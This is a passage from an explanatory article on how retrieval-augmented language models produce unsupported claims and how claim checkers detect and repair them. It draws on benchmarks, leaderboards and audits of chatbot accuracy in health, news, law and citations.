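| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

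When the text was insufficient, the models should mostly have declined to answer, but two of them gave wrong answers more than a third of the time. The sample is small, with 52 insufficient cases, and the models are from 2024. Better retrieval alone would not remove all the errors, because every model made some even with sufficient text.

Retrieved text can also make a model too willing to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 19% with it. Part of that change is desirable, since retrieval is meant to turn abstentions into right answers. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no text and 66.1% when it had text that was insufficient to answer them. The questions with insufficient text may have been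 harder than average, so the text probably explains only some of the increase.

Making the system decline whenever the text is insufficient would also block correct answers, because on larger question sets the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of those cases. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from memory, or the passage cleared up an ambiguity in the question.

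Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals, the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the operator chooses how much risk to accept before the system declines to answer. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning worked less well. After the researchers trained Mistral 7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers, it declined less often than before.

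The text the health assistant retrieves is clearly insufficient to answer "Do I have hypertension?", and a sufficiency check should catch this before the model writes anything.

A model can also answer from memory instead of from the retrieved passage, as in the earlier example of the year Google was founded. A blood pressure assistant could make the same mistake with the treatment threshold, because the old figure appeared in years of medical writing, while the new one may appear in only one retrieved passage.

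An operator can test for this by changing a fact in a passage and checking which version the model gives. According to Joren and colleagues, an earlier study by Xie and others did this by replacing a name in the passage with a wrong one. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with world leaders was similar, and their small model's answers usually matched whichever edition of Wikipedia it had. That result may not hold for current models, which have learned far more facts that could conflict with a passage.

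A model that always follows the retrieved passage will repeat the passage's mistakes. A model can also use what it learned in training to answer when retrieval misses the answer. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Google searches, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

Models sometimes overlook relevant passages in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Longer prompts also bring diminishing returns. When Joren and colleagues increased the supplied text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with enough text to answer them rose modestly, and going up to 10,000 tokens made practically no difference.

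In VerifAI, a less clear-cut example, the model failed to cite the most relevant of the ten abstracts in 22.5% of answers before fine-tuning. Most of these failures were probably missing citations, because 18.2% of its answers used information from the abstracts but cited none of them. The model therefore probably overlooked the most relevant abstract in far fewer than 22.5% of answers.

### Whether answers stay within a supplied document

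Researchers can test how well a model keeps to its sources by giving it a document directly instead of having it search for one. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) does this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 50 pages. People wrote requests for summaries, explanations and rewrites, each with an instruction to use only the document. The test has 1,719 cases in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and half of them are private so that developers can't train on them.

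Judge models grade each response in two stages. They first disqualify any response that does not fulfil the request, so a model can't score well by writing a single safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports the whole response. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists the original judges as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk that the grading is biased toward one company's models.

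Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first version with 83.6%. The second version uses the same cases but new judges, so its scores are not comparable with the first version's. The table shows results from December 2025, along with each model's score on the separate memory test.

| Model | Stays within the document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
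| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Better recall of facts does not make a model better at keeping to a document it is given. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory, but slightly worse when answering from a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about half as many questions correctly from memory as o3, but kept to the document almost twice as often. An operator choosing a model for a retrieval system should therefore look at scores for keeping to a document separately from scores for recall.

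One unsupported claim is enough to fail a long response, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the model's statements lack support. If a response contains 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, the whole response passes 67% of the time.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when summarizing articles. Each model summarizes a set of unpublished articles, and a detection model called HHEM gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means that the article does not support the summary. The current set has about 7,700 articles, some very long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance.

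AI CERTS's *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* gives early results for this set, with hallucination rates of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A small model may do well on this test by staying close to the article's wording, while a more capable one adds interpretation the article does not support. That would make the small model a good choice for summaries, but not necessarily for questions that require reasoning across several passages.

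Both leaderboards depend on automatic graders, which make mistakes. Vectara's researchers acknowledge the limits of current detection methods in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They offer a second grader, FaithJudge, which receives human-marked examples of hallucinations before judging a new response. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), hallucination rates range from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only 0.2 points apart, which is too little to justify choosing one over the other.

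Human labels provide a check on such graders. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) used 5,767 answers that six older models had written from supplied passages. People had marked every unsupported detail in these answers, and the share with at least one ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. Shen then tried to find the answers with unsupported details automatically by measuring how similar each sentence was to the passages. The best version scored 0.589 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

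Similarity worked particularly badly for GPT-4, whose unsupported answers resembled the passages more closely than its supported ones did. An answer about blood pressure could likewise say "Stage 2 hypertension means a reading of 140/90 or higher", which closely matches the guideline's wording but omits the requirement to average several readings.

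## How claims are checked against sources, and what happens to those that fail

Claim checking divides an answer into single statements and tests whether a source supports each one. The test has to be stricter than similarity, because a sentence can closely resemble its source while leaving out or changing something important. The simplest way to handle statements that fail is to delete them all, but this can also remove a lot of correct text.

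### Checking a three-claim answer

Suppose the health assistant has retrieved the guideline's table of categories (G1) and its passage on repeated readings (G2). It drafts this reply to the question about 150/95:

"A blood pressure of 150/95 is in the US guideline's stage 2 range, which the guideline bases on a single careful reading. Drinking coffee beforehand can raise the result by 10 points."

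The check has six steps:

1. Split: a program or a language model divides the draft into claims. Here each sentence contains one claim, but many sentences contain several.
2. Clarify: the system rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It" becomes "the 2025 US guideline", and "the result" becomes "a blood pressure reading".
3. Find evidence: the system picks the passages closest to each claim, or runs a new search.
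4. Entailment check: a model compares the claim with the evidence.
5. Record: the system labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Act: the system keeps the claim, deletes it, replaces it with text from the source, rewrites it or flags it for the reader.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading of 150/95 is in the 2025 US guideline's stage 2 range. | G1: 140 or higher, or 90 or higher | Supported | Keep |
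| The guideline bases this range on a single careful reading. | G2: an average of at least two readings on at least two occasions | Contradicted | Replace with the wording of G2 |
| Coffee before a measurement can raise a blood pressure reading by 10 mm Hg. | Neither passage mentions coffee | Not found | Search again, flag or delete |

Deleting the second claim would remove an error, but the person would then read only that 150/95 is in the stage 2 range, and could take that as a diagnosis. Replacing the claim gives them the warning they need. The third claim may well be true, since "not found" means only that these two passages don't settle it.

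The entailment check often produces a number. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask a model whether the source supports a claim and read off its probabilities for "Yes" and "No":

support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Any claim that scores at least 0.5 is kept. This test has only two outcomes, so it can't distinguish a claim the source contradicts from one it doesn't mention.

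VerifAI, the biomedical search engine, uses all three labels and flags claims instead of deleting them. It shows supported sentences in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradicted ones in red, and sentences without a reference in grey.

### Measuring support and citations

Factual precision is the fraction of claims that are supported. The draft about 150/95 has one supported claim out of three, so its factual precision is 33%. Deleting the other two claims would raise it to 100%. Replacing the second with a supported claim and deleting the third would also give 100%, and the reply would be more useful.

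*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of this measure. It divides text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because whole sentences are too coarse to score. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The measure assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because these fit the assumptions fairly well. Health answers fit them less well. A wrong treatment threshold can do far more harm than a wrong publication date, but each counts as one unsupported claim.

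Human checkers compared model-written biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia. It supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which uses search. PerplexityAI could have reached 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. That figure doesn't apply to single claims, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that also splits text into claims and checks each one.

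Two further measures concern citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that their own citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose an answer contains four claims and five citations:

| Claim | Citations that support it | Citations that do not | Does any retrieved passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
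| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Factual precision is 3/4, or 75%. Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, because claim 4 has no citation. Citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. A reader who follows the links can confirm only half the claims, even though the sources support three quarters of them.

Košprdić and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which only about half of the generated sentences had proper citations, and about 75% of those citations supported their claims. Current systems may do better.

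### Early methods for checking a finished draft

RARR, an early research-and-revise system, adds sources to text that a model has already written (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). A model writes questions about the draft, and the software searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant snippet. A model then compares the answers implied by the draft and the snippet, and edits the draft only if they differ. In one case, the draft said that an Indian government commission submitted its report in 2016. RARR found the right date and changed only the year, to 2015.

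The wording of a search can bias the result. In one example, a search for the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" found an article that supported it. A search for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. A checker should therefore turn a claim into a neutral question before searching.

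Gao and colleagues measured how much of the edited text the sources supported and how much of the original it preserved, because an editor could score perfectly on support by replacing the draft with a copy of a source. On answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and preserved the original intent in 90% of cases. An earlier editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but preserved the intent in only 16% of cases, often because it reduced a whole passage to one sentence.

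RARR also made new errors. In one case, it found a page about reruns of a television series on another channel and so changed a correct statement that the series had aired on NBC. It also tended to keep claims for which it found no evidence, including invented ones.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a model to check its own draft without any search. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test it, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the revised list left her out.

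The method works because a model often answers a narrow question better than a broad one. When Llama 65B, a 2023 model, answered similar list questions, only about 17% of its entries were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. It also did better on the check questions when it couldn't see its draft, because it tended to repeat the draft's mistakes when it could. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tended to agree with the stated fact whether or not it was right.

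The best version of the check raised the factual precision of biographies from 55.9% to 71.4%, and the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These figures imply that unsupported facts fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The check can't correct an error that the model would also make when asked directly. For very obscure people, PerplexityAI still did better because it could search.

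SAFE, from 2024, splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. It can therefore check subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but it needs many searches. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted about 107 searches per answer.

### Trained verifiers and newer checkers

A system can use a small model trained only for entailment checks instead of prompting a large general one. For VerifAI, Košprdić and colleagues trained a model called DeBERTa on 80% of a collection of 1,213 pairs of scientific claims and abstracts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88 on held-out pairs from the same collection but 0.44 on health claims from web searches about COVID-19. More training data raised the second score by only 0.04. An operator who saw only the first score would badly overestimate how well the checker handles patients' questions.

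Recent search-based checkers differ mainly in how they organize their searches. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable statements. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. VeriFastScore searches for whole sentences in batches, and a trained model then extracts and checks the claims together.

EAVer is a single trained model that handles all of the claim checking. It groups claims about the same person, thing or event and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it checks the claims from memory. Otherwise it searches, writes a short summary of the evidence and reuses that summary to check the other claims in the group. To train it, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 produce 1,447 worked examples from claims with known labels.

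The checkers were compared on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human labels. The overall score gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. Search counts are averages over this set and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | None | 89.7% | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 42.1% | 72.2 |
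| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (trained Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Even so, the best checker in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE ran the most searches and accepted nearly two thirds, so searching more did not make a checker stricter. EAVer again had the best overall score on the second set, but it wrongly accepted slightly more claims than VeriFastScore (41.6% against 38.3%).

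Other checkers look only at names, numbers and noun phrases, where many errors occur. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares each item with the retrieved text in wording, meaning and numerical value. The numerical test divides the number of values that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The result is zero for "150/95" and a table row that gives 140 and 90, even though the row supports the claim, because the test doesn't check whether 150 is "140 or higher". The other two tests have to make up for this.

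Jia and colleagues then make small changes to the evidence, such as removing capitals and punctuation, to see whether the claim still matches. They also remove the strongest passage, which exposes accidental matches but could also count against a true claim that only one passage supports, such as the new treatment threshold. On answers from LLaMA2-13B, the method scored 0.879 on the scale where 0.5 is chance.

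A cheaper method needs no trained verifier. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures how much less likely a language model finds a sentence when the sources are missing from its prompt:

gap = average log probability with the sources − average log probability without them

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the sources and 0.1 without them, the gap is about 1.6, which suggests that the sentence depends on the sources. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, the gap is about 0.07, and the method flags the sentence. The method works poorly on short factual answers, because a model that has already learned the answer assigns it a high probability with or without the sources. "150/95 is in the stage 2 range" could fail the check for that reason.

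On RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked the unsupported passages in model answers, this method scored between 0.717 and 0.745 on the same scale. With a small model, it used about one forty-seventh of the computing power of a large model acting as judge. The large model was more accurate, so the method is better suited to a first screening than a final decision.

### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

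Suppose 5% of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| **Total** | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

The checker flags only a small share of good claims, but good claims outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, so more than half of the claims it flags are good.

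If the system deletes every flagged claim, 10 of the remaining 912 are unsupported, or about 1.1%. In general, let *b* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *r* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share left unsupported after deletion is:

u = b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Readers see whole answers, so the share of answers with an unsupported claim matters too. If 5% of claims are unsupported and these occur independently, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one. If 1.1% are unsupported, the chance is still about 20%.

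Errors are not fully independent in practice. Min and colleagues found more unsupported facts towards the end of biographies, and suggest that early mistakes lead to later ones. When errors cluster, fewer answers contain any for a given error rate, but those that do tend to contain several.

The repair study by Mulakkayala and colleagues reports results for a real checker on 6,921 claims that they could match to the human annotations in RAGTruth. The checker caught 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (86%) but also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 others (27%). At those rates, a checker would catch 43 of the 50 unsupported claims in the example above and wrongly flag about 257 good ones. Deleting every flagged claim would leave about 1.0% unsupported, almost the same as with the checker in that example, but would remove more than five times as many good claims.

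An operator can adjust this balance by moving the cut-off. When the researchers flagged only claims with a support score below 0.1 instead of 0.5, false alarms fell by 451, but the checker missed 83 more unsupported claims. That trade may be acceptable for a travel guide but not for a medication leaflet.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a way to score claims and set the cut-off. For each passage, the system multiplies the passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the highest product becomes the claim's score. The system calibrates the cut-off on claims that a language model has labelled as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Errors in those labels affect the cut-off, so it would help to have people check a sample of them.

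### Deletion, replacement and rewriting compared

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing answers from RAGTruth, which covers summaries, question answering and text written from structured data. A detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. According to the human annotations, 740 of these contained unsupported text and 176 were clean. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so these were never repaired.

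The system split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and the checker marked 3,014 for repair. The researchers then produced three versions of each answer:

- **Deletion** removed every marked claim.
- **Replacement** substituted the closest fragment of the source, or deleted the claim if the fragment failed a second check.
- **Rewriting** asked a model to correct the claim. If the result failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

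Before accepting new text, the system also looked for numbers, dates and names that were absent from the source.

One answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, replacement inserted "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

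Three language models then judged whether each complete answer contained unsupported content. The table gives the share of answers that each judge flagged, with some figures calculated from the published differences.

| Judge | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

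All three judges ranked deletion first, then replacement and then rewriting, although the difference between the last two was not statistically reliable for Llama. Deletion kept 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1%. Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the marked claims (1,642), because the system accepted only 913 rewrites and 459 replacements.

The order of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. Before any repair, Qwen flagged 74.4% of the 176 clean answers as faulty, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. Gemma's rate was so high that its ratings could hardly show an improvement. Qwen's ratings showed the largest improvement, but the same Qwen model was also the checker, so it may have been less likely to flag claims it had already passed.

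The system also edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the human annotators missed, but the checker's high false-alarm rate suggests that many did not. On clean answers, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%.

A repaired answer can retain more text without retaining more of its original meaning. In one restaurant description, replacement turned a claim about the atmosphere into "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming", which the study counted as retained text. A system could also get a perfect grounding score by deleting everything. Nobody assessed whether the repaired answers were useful or readable, so the results can't show which method readers would prefer.

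When the source contradicts a claim in a health answer, replacing the claim with a guideline's exact wording seems the best default, because this corrects the error with little risk of adding a new one. Rewriting makes more sense when only part of a sentence is wrong, as with the arrest date.

### Objections to claim checking

A common objection is that the checker may share the writer's mistakes. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose 20 of the 50 unsupported claims come from a false belief that both models have learned. The checker passes all 20 and catches 80% of the other 30, so it misses 26 claims instead of 10. Once the claims that fail the check are deleted, about 2.8% of the remaining claims are unsupported instead of 1.1%.

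Defenders of self-checking reply that a model often answers better when asked about a fact separately, and the results of Dhuliawala and colleagues support this. They also suggest adding a search at the checking step, which addresses the problem more directly. Using models from different companies may also help, but these models can still have learned the same error from the same websites.

Splitting a text into claims can also lose some claims or strip them of their conditions. "The guideline recommends medication if your average is 140/90 or higher" could become "the guideline recommends medication", which means something else. Zheng and colleagues compared the claims extracted by three checkers with human-labelled claims on FaStFact-Bench. EAVer scored 74 out of 100, SAFE 57 and FActScore 31. A low score can mean that a checker split the text too finely or that it missed claims, and any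 missed claim would reach the reader unchecked.

Defenders of splitting usually argue that checking whole sentences is worse. A sentence with one wrong date and three correct facts either fails completely or needs a label such as "partly supported", which people apply inconsistently. A careful splitter can also keep conditions attached to their claims. Bouke scores the original sentences instead, so a sentence gets only one score even if it contains several claims.

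Checkers also reject true claims when they look in the wrong place. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported. Three were labelling mistakes, typically because the evidence was on a Wikipedia page other than the subject's own. For another seven, Wikipedia often didn't directly contradict the claim but didn't mention it where one would expect. One of these was that an actor had donated to charity, which Wikipedia could easily omit even if it were true.

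It is reasonable for a medical assistant to include only claims that its sources support, even if this leaves out some true ones. But a lack of support doesn't justify telling the reader that a claim is false. Keeping "contradicted" and "not found" separate allows the system to delete the first kind of claim and search again for the second. If it still finds nothing, it can flag the claim, as VerifAI does.

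The last objection is that checking takes too much time and computation. An answer with 30 claims may need dozens of searches and model calls, and the person has to wait for them. Developers of newer checkers reply that related claims can share evidence. All three claims about 150/95 concern blood pressure measurement, so a single search might cover them. By grouping claims, EAVer averages only 3.1 searches per answer.

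Part of that saving comes from skipping the search when EAVer is confident, so the first objection applies again. A model that is confident in the old treatment threshold could approve it without a search. An operator can guard against this by requiring a search for every threshold, dose and date, and letting the model skip it only for facts that rarely change.

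## When the source is wrong, out of date, misread or missing

A claim supported by its source can still be false if the source is wrong on that point, out of date or not applicable to the question. For example, a bus timetable might contain a misprint, be last year's, or be the Sunday timetable when the passenger is travelling on a Monday. An assistant that copies the departure time exactly will mislead the passenger in all three cases, and a claim check against the timetable will still pass the answer.

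Let *s* be the probability that a source really supports a claim that has passed the check, and *a* the probability that the source is right, current and applicable. If the two are independent and every unsupported claim counts as false, then:

P(true) = s × a

With invented values of 0.99 for *s* and 0.95 for *a*, about 94% of the claims are true. A perfect checker would raise that only to 95%, while perfect sources would raise it to 99%.

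An entailment check can't estimate *a*, because it compares the claim with the passage and nothing else.

### Old figures and wrong dates

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, explains that staff annotated the answers by hand, judging whether each was accurate, up to date, open about its sources, consistent from day to day and balanced on political questions.

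Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. However, several of the errors came from correct numbers.

The Turkish news site TRT Haber describes one about migrants who crossed the Channel in small boats. The question was how many had arrived in the first half of 2026. Most models got it right, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out where the number came from:

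14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The first figure was the total for the year up to and including 1 August, and the second was the number of arrivals in July. Subtracting the second from the first gave the arrivals for January to June plus one day in August. The result would have covered only the first half of the year if the total had ended on 31 July.

A claim checker could easily miss this error because both inputs have a source and the subtraction is correct. To catch it, the checker has to record the start and end dates for each figure and test whether the periods fit together. It is safer to look for a published half-year total and calculate one only if there isn't one.

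Other answers were out of date. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A page written before the change would fully support each outdated answer.

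Some models also stated a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The source may be accurate and current, but it doesn't apply to the person asking.

Twenty-two questions about British public life are too few to estimate a general error rate. The valuable part of the design is the daily repetition, because a single round would have shown whether the football answer was right that day, but not that it kept changing.

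### Answers that misreport their sources

A reliable source doesn't help if the answer attributes a claim to it that it doesn't contain. The largest study of this problem in news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They evaluated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

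The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. So at least 11% had a serious sourcing problem without a major accuracy problem. Readers of those answers might have learned nothing false about the event, but they would have had trouble confirming what they read or would have credited the wrong outlet.

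beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The average across all four is therefore a poor guide to any one product.

A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the study classifies the sourcing errors. These include invented links, unverifiable claims about a source, false statements about whether a source is available, and crediting the wrong outlet for syndicated material, which one organization writes and others reprint.

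The assistants did somewhat better than in a smaller BBC study from February 2025. At a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU still cited the October figures when it called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

A newer test is a better guide to accuracy, though not to attribution. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day stories from six regional BBC services, over 14 days in February 2026. The best systems answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly only hours after the events, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answer themselves. People who ask about the news don't supply answer options,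 so the lower result is closer to real use.

SourceCheckup, an automated method by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), measures the same kind of failure in medicine. It splits a model's answer into statements, opens the web pages that the answer cites and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. The researchers tested seven models, all now old, on 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited pages did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement.

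SourceCheckup doesn't measure whether the medical information is true. An audit in BMJ Open came closer by assessing the accuracy and completeness of five chatbots' answers. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the answers to questions with clear evidence were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, the claim that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer is true even if it links to a page about asthma.

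Lawyers especially need correct citations because courts check them. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. Their *Hallucination-Free?* counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a real source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had promoted retrieval as a solution to invented cases. These figures apply to the versions tested and are no guide to current ones.

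A model can also confuse one person with another. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested eight chatbots on election questions. Nearly 40% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. Claude described a North Carolina congressman as a former school superintendent, which was true of somebody else. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania. The deadline was a week earlier, so a voter who relied on the answer could have applied too late.

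### References that don't exist and references that don't help

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, checked all 45 of the report's references. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five were accurate. Another 28 resembled an identifiable source but had a paraphrased title, a wrong author or some other false detail. The other 12 were too vague to match to any source.

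KPMG withdrew its report on agentic AI in June 2026. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had by then called the report's claims about their use of AI untrue or misleading. GPTZero suspects that an AI referencing tool produced the citations. KPMG said only that it was reviewing what had happened.

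GPTZero also judged whether the 33 identifiable sources supported the claims attached to them. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Garbled, but identifiable | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. Five references are far too few to conclude that garbled ones are more likely to support their claims, but software that checked only whether each source existed would have passed the four accurate references that did not fully support theirs.

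Some of the mismatches are hard to spot without reading the source. One case study credited a Dutch telecoms company with using AI agents, but the "agents" in the cited article were human staff. Another said a Japanese railway used AI agents to predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. GPTZero sells a product for finding such errors, so it has an incentive to look for them. However, it published its verdicts, many with reasons, and readers can repeat most of the checks.

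According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero found hundreds of invented citations in at least 53 papers from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. Some of the citations listed authors and journals that don't exist. Others were based on real papers but had a detail changed, such as an author's initials expanded into a guessed first name.

Checking that a reference exists is much easier than checking that it supports a claim. To check existence, software searches the open web and academic databases for the title, authors and year. It needs no knowledge of the subject and doesn't have to open the paper.

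To check whether a source supports a claim, someone needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. They have to find the relevant passage in perhaps 30 pages, work out which part of the sentence the reference is meant to back, and judge whether the passage supports the whole claim. For example, a study of 40 young men can't support a statement about adults in general, even if the study is real.

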